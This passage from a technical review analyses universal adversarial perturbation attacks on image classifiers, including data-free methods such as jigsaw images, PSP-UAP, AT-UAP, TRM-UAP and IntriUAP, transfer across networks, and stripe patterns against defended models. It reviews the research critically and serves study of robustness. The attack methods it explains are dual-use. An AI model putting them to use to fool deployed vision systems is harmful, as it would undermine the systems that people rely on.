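Cosine similarity is almost the same as the Pearson correlation between image and sum in the 2020 analysis, except that the Pearson coefficient first subtracts each vector's mean. In the four-class example, the cosine similarity between the image's logits and those of the sum is 0.77. Doubling all the logits would leave the similarity unchanged, so the optimiser cannot lower the loss just by rescaling them, which would not affect the prediction. Losses that reward strong activations can be lowered this way.

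The 2020 analysis suggests directly rewarding the perturbation for dominating the photograph, by maximising the similarity between the logits for the perturbation alone and those for the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than the loss above on four of five networks, with 80.2% on ResNet-152 compared with 90.2%. Combining the two losses also did worse than using the loss above alone. Although successful perturbations dominate the photograph, training for this directly isn't the best objective.

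"Jigsaw" images are random patchworks designed to replace photographs in training. They share two properties with natural images: neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and coarse and fine patterns occur together. A program can produce them during training, which takes much less computation than optimising 10,000 class impressions. The table compares fooling ratios in per cent for different training inputs. The averages cover these three networks as well as AlexNet and VGG-19.

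| Training input | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 40.3 | 72.3 | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7 | 76.1 | 49.9 | 67.9 |
| Flat images | 39.9 | 81.3 | 29.9 | 62.1 |
| Jigsaw, one frequency | 78.6 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
| Jigsaw, varied frequencies | 87.6 | 89.5 | 65.4 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 90.5 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 94.2 |

On VGG-16, even flat images gave a higher fooling ratio than the boundary-based algorithm reached with 10,000 photographs. On GoogLeNet, flat images and noise did badly, but jigsaw images made up nearly all the difference.

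### Do images really act like noise?

The table counts against a literal reading of the 2020 conclusion. If photographs were only noise to the perturbation, real noise should be an adequate substitute, but it clearly was not on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The 2020 paper itself reports that white images and Gaussian noise gave worse results than photographs. Its correlation analysis examined perturbations that had already been trained on images, so it shows that a finished perturbation can overwhelm a photograph, but not what data is needed to train such a perturbation.

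Training images also affect which wrong answer the perturbation produces. When the perturbation was trained on the full range of ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 classified 90.1% of perturbed images as "brain coral". *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that perturbations trained on pictures of a single class led to a different dominant label for each class: "candle" for quilts, "dome" for tow trucks and "pillow" for scoreboards. Repeated runs on the same class usually gave the same label, so the training images were not acting as interchangeable noise.

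Zhang and colleagues used this result to argue against a suggestion by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images. If they did, the dominant label should not depend on the training class, and random noise should often produce it too. But when Zhang and colleagues added random noise, VGG-16 classified only 50 of 50,000 images as brain coral.

The content of the attacked image also matters. Two perturbations from separate runs on VGG-16 left the predictions for 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images unchanged, with 1,028 images in common. If resistance were random, the overlap would be about 34. The resistant images tend to have more fine, repetitive detail.

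Together with the COCO results, the correlation analysis supports the claim that an attacker can do without the original photographs but, on most networks, needs inputs with some of the structure of natural images. The correlation analysis doesn't prove that the attacker needs no data.

Very few real photographs are needed to supply that structure. With random rotations, crops and flips, 32 ImageNet images gave fooling ratios of 93.5% on VGG-16 and 91.8% on ResNet-50. Jigsaw images reached 89.5% on VGG-16, so an attacker with a few dozen suitable photographs would do better to use them. However, the 32 images came from the target models' training set, and the paper doesn't test samples this small from other collections.

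### The cost of substitution

The table below gives fooling ratios in per cent for both methods. The last column gives the ratios for the cosine loss with only photographs of quilts as training images.

| Network | 2020 method, ImageNet | 2020 method, COCO | Cosine, ImageNet | Cosine, jigsaw | Cosine, quilts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.2 | 89.9 | 96.5 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 88.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
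| VGG-16 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| VGG-19 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 96.4 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.1 | 79.9 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 77.6 |

The first two columns measure different tasks. The perturbation trained on ImageNet could push images into any wrong class, while the one trained on COCO had to push them into a single sink class, and its figures are averages over eight choices of that class. The COCO figures are 2 points lower on VGG-16 and 10 lower on ResNet-152, but these gaps don't isolate the effect of changing the training images. The survey by Zhang and colleagues puts both sets of figures in one table without noting that the tasks differ.

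The difference in task probably explains most of the gap. On GoogLeNet, the substitute images appear to do 12 points worse in the table, but they did only 0.9 points worse when both collections were used for the sink-class task. The 2020 paper describes the difference between the collections as marginal in general.

For the cosine loss, the comparison between ImageNet and jigsaw images is fair because only the inputs changed. Using jigsaw images lowered performance by 3 points on GoogLeNet, 5 on AlexNet, 8 on VGG-16, 10 on VGG-19 and 25 on ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison, in which the jigsaw method averages 1.6 points higher than the boundary-based algorithm with real data, but that algorithm was already out of date. Their own method averaged about 10 points lower with jigsaw images than with real photographs.

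### Why ResNet-152 loses the most

The jigsaw paper does not explain the large loss on ResNet-152. General robustness cannot be the reason, because ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet were about equally robust to perturbations made from ImageNet photographs. ResNet-152 kept its prediction on 4,890 validation images and GoogLeNet on 4,745, yet GoogLeNet lost only 3 points with jigsaw images.

The substitutes' lack of variety is a more likely cause. Training on quilts alone led to a drop of 13 points on ResNet-152 and only 3 to 6 on the other networks. The quilt pictures are real photographs, so the artificial appearance of jigsaw images cannot be the only cause. The number of images seems to matter less, since 32 photographs from the general training set were enough for ResNet-50, a smaller network in the same family.

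An earlier method suggests that the problem may also involve texture. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) maximises layer activations, as GD-UAP does, with two main changes. It randomly switches off some activations and averages the loss over ten such passes. It also starts from a texture of repeated circles instead of noise, and adds a loss term that keeps the perturbation close to that texture.

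The first change rewards activations that stay strong on average under random switching-off, known as dropout. Liu and colleagues describe this as maximising the model's uncertainty, but researchers who use dropout to estimate uncertainty look at how much the outputs vary between passes, which this loss does not measure. The table shows how each change affects the fooling ratio, in per cent, with no substitute images in the loss.

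| Perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle texture, no training | 43.7 | 43.6 | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 45.5 | 40.7 | 35.6 | 28.9 |
| Dropout only | 48.5 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| GD-UAP with texture | 51.6 | 46.8 | 63.7 | 50.4 |
| Dropout and texture | 53.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 53.5 |

Adding the texture to GD-UAP raised the fooling ratio by 28 points on ResNet-50 and 21 on ResNet-152, but by only 6 on each VGG network. Dropout alone added 1 to 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ResNets gained more because deeper networks carry strong texture information in their shallow and middle layers. Both ResNets were much easier to fool than one would have concluded from GD-UAP's results with a noise start.

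Their choice of circles may have depended on photographs, because they compared eight textures by their fooling ratios on ResNet-50, which ranged from 45.8% to 65.8%.

When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise as a substitute for images, their full method improved from 53.1% to 70.7% on VGG-16 but fell from 53.5% to 46.4% on ResNet-152. They describe the ResNet results as similar to those of the boundary-based algorithm with real data, although they list 84.1% for that algorithm on ResNet-152. Noise was also a much better substitute on VGG-16 than on ResNet-152 in the jigsaw experiments. Substitutes that work on one network can therefore fail on another. Neither paper separates the effect of depth from other differences between ResNets and VGG networks.

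## Using the perturbation itself as training data

Jigsaw images did worse than photographs on every network, and much worse on ResNet-152. Lee and colleagues proposed training on the unfinished perturbation instead. Their method, PSP-UAP (PSP stands for "pseudo-semantic prior"), cuts pieces out of the perturbation during training and treats them as images to attack.

The idea came from a perturbation that Lee and colleagues were computing on the network DenseNet-121. After 900 steps, the network classified the whole pattern, shown alone, as a safe, but classified crops of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. They concluded that a perturbation contains varied, image-like content. Heatmaps of the areas that influenced each prediction are better evidence for this than the labels, because a classifier assigns some class to any input, including noise. The heatmaps differed between crops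 even when the labels were the same. This suggests that the network responds to different features in different crops, which makes the crops more varied training inputs than plain noise.

### The training loop

At each step, PSP-UAP adds noise z to the current perturbation v. It cuts ten random regions out of z + v and enlarges each to full size, which gives the samples x₁ to x₁₀. Enlarging a region makes its patterns coarser, so the samples contain structure at several scales, as the jigsaw images did. PSP-UAP then adds v again, at its normal size, to every sample, so v is both part of the training image and the attack on it.

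Next, the method applies one of three randomly chosen transformations to each sample: rotating it by up to 6 degrees, rescaling it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cutting it into four blocks and shuffling them. Attacks on single images often use such transformations to stop the perturbation from fitting one network too closely. PSP-UAP then updates v to strengthen the activations and limits every value of v to ±10. It uses GD-UAP's loss but leaves out the deepest layers on some networks. Training lasts at most 10,000 steps.

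### Weighting the samples

Some samples are much easier to disrupt than others, and PSP-UAP gives more weight to the hard ones. Let P be the network's class probabilities for a transformed sample, and Q its probabilities for the same sample with v added. The weight is

w = 1 / KL(P‖Q),  where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_c ln(P_c / Q_c)

The sum runs over the classes c. The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Here are two invented samples with three classes:

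| Sample | P | Q | KL divergence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.085 | 11.7 |

The perturbation changes the top class for A but not for B, so B gets about 14 times as much weight. The formula sets no upper limit on the weight, so a sample with a divergence of 0.001 would have a weight of 1,000 and could dominate the step.

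Lee and colleagues' printed loss misplaces the weight w. It contains log(w·a), where a is the norm of a layer's activations, which equals log w + log a. If the optimiser treats w as a constant, log w adds a constant to the loss and doesn't affect the update. If the optimiser also differentiates w, it lowers the loss by reducing the KL divergence, which favours perturbations that leave predictions unchanged. Since they report that the weighting generally raised the fooling ratio, their code presumably multiplies the logarithm by w instead.

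### AT-UAP and TRM-UAP

PSP-UAP's main competitors are AT-UAP and TRM-UAP, which *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) described as the state of the art among data-free methods.

AT-UAP trains the perturbation on inputs that resist it. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) start with a flat grey image, add noise of up to ±16 and pick a class at random. They alter the image over ten gradient steps until the network confidently assigns it to that class, although a person would see nothing recognisable in it. They then update the universal perturbation to lower that class's logit. These inputs serve the same purpose as class impressions but are quick enough to generate afresh during training, which takes 1,000 steps with 32 inputs each. On ResNet-152, the fooling ratio was 73% with the class-directed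 changes, but only 26% with the grey image alone and 19% with Gaussian noise.

A second term in AT-UAP's loss encourages the network to respond to all perturbed inputs in the same way. The term is log det(AᵀA), where the columns of A are the logit vectors of the perturbed inputs, each scaled to length 1. For two vectors at an angle θ, the determinant is sin²θ, so the term is 0 when they are perpendicular and −1.39 when they are 30 degrees apart. Including the term raised the fooling ratio by 0.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the network.

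TRM-UAP, by Liu and colleagues, changes the activation loss. It splits each layer's responses before ReLU into positive and negative ones, with norms ‖C₊‖ and ‖C₋‖, and maximises

Σ log ‖C₊‖ − α Σ log ‖C₋‖

where α sets the importance of the negative part. Each sum leaves out the deepest layers, with a separate cut-off. If a layer's responses are 3 and −4, moving the −4 to −2 gains nothing under GD-UAP's loss, because ReLU sets both values to zero. TRM-UAP rewards the change, since further steps may push the response above zero, where it starts to affect the next layer. The dilate loss of Sam and co-authors does the reverse and rewards strongly negative responses. Liu and colleagues found that their negative term raised fooling ratios by about 8 to 18 points for perturbations computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

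In VGG-16 too, the shallow layers produced the perturbation that better controlled the prediction. The network classified a perturbation trained on the first 80% of layers, on its own, as "theater curtain", which was also the most common label for photographs with that perturbation added. It classified a perturbation trained on the last 20% of layers as "obelisk", but the most common label for the perturbed photographs was "brass".

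PSP-UAP reuses TRM-UAP's layer cut-off and its schedule of artificial inputs, but drops the negative term. Since that schedule can include jigsaw images, the "noise" added to the perturbation may have some structure.

### Results on the attacked network

The table gives fooling ratios in per cent at a budget of 10, with every perturbation computed on the network it attacks.

| Network | Jigsaw method | AT-UAP | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP |
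|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.1 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| VGG-16 | 89.5 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| VGG-19 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 94.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 67.5 | 85.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.6 | 82.6 | 85.3 | 81.4 |
| Average | 84.05 | 87.95 | 86.39 | 89.95 |

PSP-UAP's lead comes entirely from ResNet-152. Over the other four networks it averages 91.0%, slightly below TRM-UAP's 91.1% and AT-UAP's 91.7%. On GoogLeNet it is the weakest of the four methods. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rotating, rescaling and shuffling the samples can lower the fooling ratio on the attacked network. They suggest that these changes most disturb the shallow layers, which the loss includes. This may explain the GoogLeNet result, which they don't discuss separately.

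The ResNet-152 result is still important. The jigsaw method's loss reached 90.2% on that network with ImageNet photographs, and PSP-UAP closed most of the gap without using photographs in its loss. The test with quilts alone suggested that this network needs varied inputs, and the success of using ten different crops per step fits that suggestion.

### Results on other networks

Lee and colleagues designed PSP-UAP mainly for transfer attacks. They computed a perturbation on each of the five networks and tested it on all five. Their published averages include the network used to compute the perturbation, so they don't measure transfer alone. The averages below cover only the other four networks. The last two columns show methods that trained on ImageNet images. The first, SGA-UAP, by Xuannan Liu, Yaoyao Zhong and co-authors (2023), combines gradients from small batches. The second is a version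 of AT-UAP that starts from photographs instead of grey images.

| Surrogate model | AT-UAP | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | SGA-UAP, ImageNet | AT-UAP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.3 | 44.3 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| VGG-16 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| VGG-19 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 63.5 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 59.6 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
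| Average | 59.3 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 60.4 |

PSP-UAP beats TRM-UAP by 10 points on average here, compared with less than 4 on the attacked network. The advantage is large for every surrogate except GoogLeNet.

Lee and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method "even surpasses data-dependent UAP methods". This is true for average transfer, except when GoogLeNet is the surrogate, where SGA-UAP does better. SGA-UAP also does better on the attacked network itself, by 2 to 11 points across all five networks.

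The comparison also doesn't show that pieces of a perturbation are better training data than photographs, because PSP-UAP transforms its samples to improve transfer and AT-UAP does not. A fair test would give photographs the same crops, transformations, weights and loss, but Lee and colleagues did not run one. AT-UAP was trained both with and without photographs, which allows a closer comparison, although some of its settings also changed. Photographs raised its average transfer by only 1 point. Transfer rose by 12 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate but fell by 11 with AlexNet. Li and colleagues suggest that the version trained on photographs overfits them.

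In a second set of tests, on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3, PSP-UAP's average transfer to the other three networks was 3 to 17 points higher than TRM-UAP's. Lee and colleagues had to tune TRM-UAP for these networks themselves, and at least one result suggests they didn't find its best settings. On MobileNet-v3, TRM-UAP's fooling rate was 79.7% at a budget of 8 but only 73.1% at a budget of 10, although a larger budget should make the attack easier.

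Defences also weakened PSP-UAP. When Lee and colleagues compressed the perturbed images as JPEGs, the fooling ratio of their ResNet-152 perturbation on that network fell from 85.7% to 58.6%. The same perturbation had fooling ratios of only 19.8% and 13.1% on two networks trained on adversarial examples. TRM-UAP did worse in each of these tests.

### Does the image-like content matter?

Lee and colleagues tested the components of their method separately, using ten inputs per step in every version. Crops of the perturbation generally gave higher fooling ratios than random noise, though the difference was small on AlexNet. Adding both the weights and the transformations gave the best transfer on average. On VGG-19 and Inception-v3, adding only the weights made the attack less effective against several targets.

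The most informative test combined the transformations with GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. Transforming plain noise made both methods worse, while transforming crops of the perturbation made them better. Lee and colleagues conclude that transformations help only if the inputs have semantic content, meaning features that a network associates with objects.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, though it does show that the crops are useful. Crops of a perturbation differ from noise in having smooth areas and patterns at several scales, whether or not those patterns resemble objects. Jigsaw images share these properties, and they work better than noise even though they contain no objects. Separating the effect of structure from that of semantic content would require cropping and transforming jigsaw images or other textures in the same way.

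### The images that decide when training stops

Like GD-UAP, PSP-UAP measures the fooling ratio at regular intervals during training. Training stops once the ratio has failed to beat its previous best a set number of times. Lee and colleagues do not say which images they used to measure it. They took the procedure from TRM-UAP, whose paper does not identify its substitute dataset either.

The best available clue is the example training command in the instructions for TRM-UAP's public code, which names ImageNet as the validation dataset. The stopping test may use ImageNet images, perhaps even the validation images on which Liu and colleagues report their results, or the program may use ImageNet only to evaluate the finished perturbation. Either way, it would remain unclear what PSP-UAP did.

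The effect is probably small. The published algorithm returns the last perturbation, not the best one, so the test can change only the length of training. AT-UAP avoids the problem by always training for 1,000 steps. PSP-UAP used more real data during tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the transformations and the number of crops using 1,000 ImageNet training images. They also searched for the best layer cut-off on each network, which ranged from all layers on AlexNet to the first 20% on Inception-v3. For each network, they also tuned a temperature that flattens the probabilities before the method computes the weights. The temperature mattered less. Using the same value for every network lowered the average fooling ratio by at most 2.4 points for any of the five main surrogates.

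### Vision transformers

All the networks so far are convolutional. A vision transformer instead divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. Lee and colleagues tested one vision transformer, DeiT3, and a recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. The table gives fooling ratios in per cent, and its last column is the average over the five main networks.

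| Method | Surrogate model | On ConvNeXt-B | On DeiT3 | On the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-UAP | ConvNeXt-B | 40.7 | 10.1 | 34.7 |
| PSP-UAP | ConvNeXt-B | 86.6 | 13.9 | 59.5 |
| TRM-UAP | DeiT3 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 36.0 |
| PSP-UAP | DeiT3 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 43.1 |

Even with full access to DeiT3, PSP-UAP fooled it on only 9.5% of images, about what a random pattern achieves on many convolutional networks. The same perturbation fooled the five older networks more than four times as often. PSP-UAP works well on ConvNeXt-B, which is also recent, so DeiT3's recency doesn't explain the failure.

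Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which both they and Liu and colleagues designed for convolutional layers. They add that universal attacks that use training data appear to have the same weakness, but they didn't test any on DeiT3. A loss based on the model's logits instead of its activations might work. Their result shows a limit of these two methods but doesn't establish that DeiT3 resists universal perturbations.

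### Other recent data-free methods

*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) presents IntriUAP, a method that computes a perturbation from the network's weights without any substitute images. It assumes that the non-linear steps have a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning they never enlarge the difference between two inputs. ReLU satisfies this condition. Only the linear layers can then amplify a perturbation, and each layer amplifies one direction most, called its leading singular vector. For example, a layer that multiplies one value by 3 and another by 0.5 amplifies a change to the first value most. IntriUAP aligns the perturbation with these vectors throughout the network.

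Khrulkov and Oseledets also used singular vectors, but they computed them from the response of the whole network up to a chosen layer. That response depends on the image, because the image determines which values ReLU sets to zero. Yan and Tian avoid this dependence by treating the linear layers separately. The drawback is that a ReLU may partly block a direction that the layer before it amplifies strongly.

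IntriUAP reportedly matches the best data-free methods in transfer attacks on models that satisfy the method's assumptions. When the attacker could see only half of the linear layers, the success rate fell by 4%. The method is therefore relevant to partial model access as well as missing data, although the attacker still needs some of the target's weights.

Data-free training can also be used to protect photographs. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal perturbation that protects them from malicious editing with diffusion-based image generators. The perturbation makes the editing model respond to a photograph as if it had the content of a chosen target image. The data-free version trains on Gaussian noise or jigsaw images and needs only the target image. The paper reports that this version remains reliable,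 but that training on real photographs can make the effect stronger and more consistent.

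## Computing the perturbation on one network and using it on another

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods as transfer attacks, all with VGG-19 as the surrogate model. They concluded, as "a good rule of thumb", that a method with a higher white-box fooling ratio also transfers better. The table gives their fooling ratios in per cent, ordered by the result on VGG-19.

| Method | VGG-19 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
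|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | 43.6 | 38.2 | 30.7 | 26.3 |
| Dilate loss | 52.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 30.4 |
| GD-UAP | 64.7 | 55.7 | 40.9 | 35.8 |
| Class impressions | 72.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 51.7 |
| Boundary-based | 77.8 | 73.5 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| NAG | 83.8 | 80.6 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| DF-UAP | 92.5 | 83.4 | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| T-UAP | 94.0 | 84.7 | – | 36.4 |

NAG trains a generator on ImageNet images to produce a variety of perturbations. DF-UAP is the survey's name for a 2020 method from Zhang's own group that trains on substitute photographs. T-UAP, from *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020), is designed for transfer.

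On VGG-16, the eight methods rank in the same order as on VGG-19, but this is weak support for the rule because the two networks differ by only three layers. On ResNet-152, the order holds for the six weakest methods but not for the two strongest. T-UAP drops from 94.0% to 36.4% and DF-UAP from 92.5% to 35.4%, which puts them level with GD-UAP. The boundary-based algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which is much weaker on VGG-19, drops only from 77.8% to 58.0%.

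These figures come from different papers, so the rows differ in more than the method. DF-UAP may have had a harder task than the others. The survey lists it among the methods that don't use ImageNet images, and that version of DF-UAP pushed images into one sink class.

### The same comparison in one setup

In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reran older methods alongside their own, SGA-UAP, at a budget of 10. They ran SGA-UAP and a plain baseline, SPGD, with both a cross-entropy loss and a loss on the logits. SPGD averages the gradient over a batch of images and moves every pixel value one step in the direction of the averaged gradient's sign. GAP is another method that trains a generator. The table gives the fooling ratios in per cent, again with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

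| Method | VGG-19 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based | 77.8 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| GAP | 79.1 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
| SPGD, cross-entropy | 92.9 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 42.1 |
| SPGD, logits | 93.9 | 86.6 | 44.5 | 54.9 | 48.2 |
| SGA-UAP, logits | 96.1 | 91.3 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| SGA-UAP, cross-entropy | 97.4 | 93.4 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 45.5 |

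The boundary-based algorithm matches the survey's fooling ratio on VGG-19 but reaches less than half of the survey's 58.0% on ResNet-152. The gap is just as large with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where the fooling ratio is 29.4% in the rerun and 63.4% in the original paper.

The rerun is probably the better guide to how the old algorithm compares with newer ones. Hashemi and colleagues copied the original figure for the boundary-based algorithm but apparently ran GAP themselves, and they got 30.3% for GAP from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues got 29.5%. Both results are far below the figure that everyone copies for the weaker boundary-based algorithm. The original experiment may have used a trained copy of ResNet-152 that was more vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks, although nobody seems to have checked.

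If so, the survey's most striking exception comes largely from mixing sources. In the common setup, stronger white-box attacks do tend to transfer better to ResNet-152, with one reversal among the strongest. The rule is still rough. GAP does best on AlexNet, despite its low ratio on VGG-19. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate and the logit loss, SGA-UAP has a lower white-box ratio than SPGD (86.5% against 88.9%) but averages 5 points more on the other four networks. PSP-UAP also did worse than SGA-UAP on the surrogate but transferred better on average. Once methods exceed about 90% on the surrogate, their white-box ratios are a poor guide to which will transfer best.

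### Adding up gradients before taking a step

SGA-UAP addresses a weakness of attacks that follow only the sign of the gradient. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a pixel's gradient is 0.70 on one batch of images and −0.01 on the next. SPGD moves the pixel up one step and then down one step, so the steps cancel even though the first gradient is 70 times as large. If the attacker adds the gradients before taking the sign, the sum is 0.69 and the pixel moves up.

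A large batch averages out many such conflicts. But Liu and colleagues argue that large batches also lead the optimisation to sharp optima, where the perturbation closely fits its training images and surrogate but loses much of its effect on other images and networks. They wanted to combine the stability of large batches with the randomness of small ones.

For the VGG networks and ResNet-152, SGA-UAP therefore draws 250 images and takes 100 trial steps on a temporary copy of v, each using 10 of the images. It then discards the copy, adds up the 100 gradients and takes a single signed step from the original v. The gradients thus come from different points near v, but v itself moves only in their overall direction.

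With the cross-entropy loss, this raised the average fooling ratio on the four networks other than the surrogate by 4.9 to 6.5 points over SPGD, depending on the surrogate. The method also takes more computation, since its 100 trial steps require 1,000 image gradients, while one SPGD step requires 250. To test whether the extra computation explained the gain, Liu and colleagues ran a version that made the same trial steps but kept the final position of the temporary copy instead of adding up the gradients. This version did clearly worse, so adding up the gradients matters.

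However, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), which proposes a competing method called DM-UAP, reports a later test in which SGA-UAP and AT-UAP sometimes did worse than SPGD.

On at least some targets, using two surrogates can help more than improving the optimiser. When Liu and colleagues averaged the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16, SGA-UAP fooled GoogLeNet on 66.2% of images, compared with 53.7% using VGG-16 alone. The fooling ratio rose by only 2 points on ResNet-152 and fell by almost 5 points on VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16.

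### Exciting the first layer

Hashemi and colleagues looked for what different networks have in common. They averaged each layer's feature maps for an image, then compared the averages across networks with a structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. In the first layer, VGG-16 scored 0.94 with VGG-19 and 0.57 with ResNet-152. By the sixth layer, the scores had fallen to 0.60 and 0.01. They inferred that a perturbation that strongly excites the surrogate's first layer should also excite the first layer of other networks.

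T-UAP trains a generator that turns random numbers into a perturbation, and it minimises

Loss = −α · CE(x + v) − (1 − α) · log ‖A₁(x + v)‖

Here CE is the cross-entropy for the true class, which is high when the surrogate gives that class a low probability. A₁ is the average feature map of the first layer. The second term is Fast Feature Fool's loss restricted to one layer and applied to a perturbed photograph. Hashemi and colleagues set α to 0.7 and trained on 10,000 ImageNet images. The table gives fooling ratios in per cent at a budget of 10.

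| Surrogate model | On VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-18 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.7 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 36.3 |
| VGG-19 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 47.2 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 90.4 |

Transfer is far from symmetrical. A perturbation computed on ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 86.2% of images, slightly more than one computed on VGG-19, but a perturbation computed on VGG-16 fools ResNet-152 on only 36.3%. The similarity between first layers can't explain this, because the similarity index is the same in both directions. Belonging to the same family doesn't explain it either, since the ResNet-152 perturbation did worse on ResNet-18 than on either VGG network. The VGG networks are easier to fool with a perturbation computed on another network, so using them often as targets makes transfer methods look more effective. Weng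 and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the target, with universal perturbations transferring less well to GoogLeNet than to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models.

Hashemi and colleagues recommend a deep surrogate, and ResNet-152 was the best of the four they tried. T-UAP perturbations computed on ResNet-152 beat GAP's by 16 points on VGG-16 and 12 on VGG-19. The gain was only 6 points when the perturbations were computed on VGG-16 and used on ResNet-152.

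It is unclear how much of this comes from the first-layer term, because Hashemi and colleagues don't report transfer without it. In white-box tests, removing the term (α = 1) lowered the average fooling ratio from 91.3% to 84.7%, but most of the difference comes from VGG-19, where the ratio dropped from 93.8% to 71.9%. On the other three networks, the term added between 0.3 and 2.3 points. Using the term alone (α = 0) changed only 7% of predictions, so exciting the first layer isn't enough to fool even the surrogate.

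### Stripes against defended networks

All the targets so far were undefended networks. Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, attacked networks that had some defence against adversarial examples. They had noticed that perturbations computed on a defended network have coarser patterns than those computed on an undefended one, and that neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction. They therefore tried to give perturbations from an undefended surrogate the same structure, hoping that defended targets would be more vulnerable to them.

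Their method, RHP (regionally homogeneous perturbations), uses a tiny network to turn the surrogate's gradient into a perturbation. By default, this network divides the image into columns one pixel wide and adjusts the gradient with a scale and a shift learned for each column. With so few parameters and 5,000 training images, the network can't tailor its output to each image and produces nearly the same pattern for every gradient. Li and colleagues exploit this by feeding the trained network zeros instead of a gradient, which yields one fixed perturbation of vertical stripes.

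They computed the stripes on Inception-v3 and tested them on nine defended models at budgets of 16 and 32. They measured the increase in the error rate, which is a stricter measure than the fooling ratio. The table gives the increase in percentage points for five of the defences.

| Defence | Boundary-based, budget 16 | RHP, budget 16 | RHP, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from the input | 1.9 | 26.8 | 57.5 |
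| Random resizing and padding | 2.4 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| Training on adversarial examples made in advance | 1.9 | 24.6 | 57.0 |
| Training on adversarial examples made during training | 0.0 | 2.4 | 25.8 |
| The same, with feature denoising | −0.1 | 2.4 | 24.5 |

The stripes did far more damage than the boundary-based perturbation to the first three models. At a budget of 16, they had almost no effect on the last two, which were both trained on adversarial examples generated afresh as training went on. RHP didn't defeat this strongest kind of defence until the budget was more than three times the usual 10.

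Another test suggests that most of the effect comes from the striped shape. Li and colleagues tried stripes with randomly chosen signs, without any optimisation, on the model in the third row. These raised the error rate by 14.0 points, more than half of RHP's 24.6. The best attack that computes a new perturbation for every image raised it by only 10.8 points in the same comparison. Defences that learn from fine-grained noise may give little protection against coarse patterns of any kind.

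The stripes that Li and colleagues computed on a segmentation network also worked on another task. When added to the inputs of an object detector, they lowered its average precision from 69.2 to 31.6.

### Generators trained on paintings, comics and X-rays

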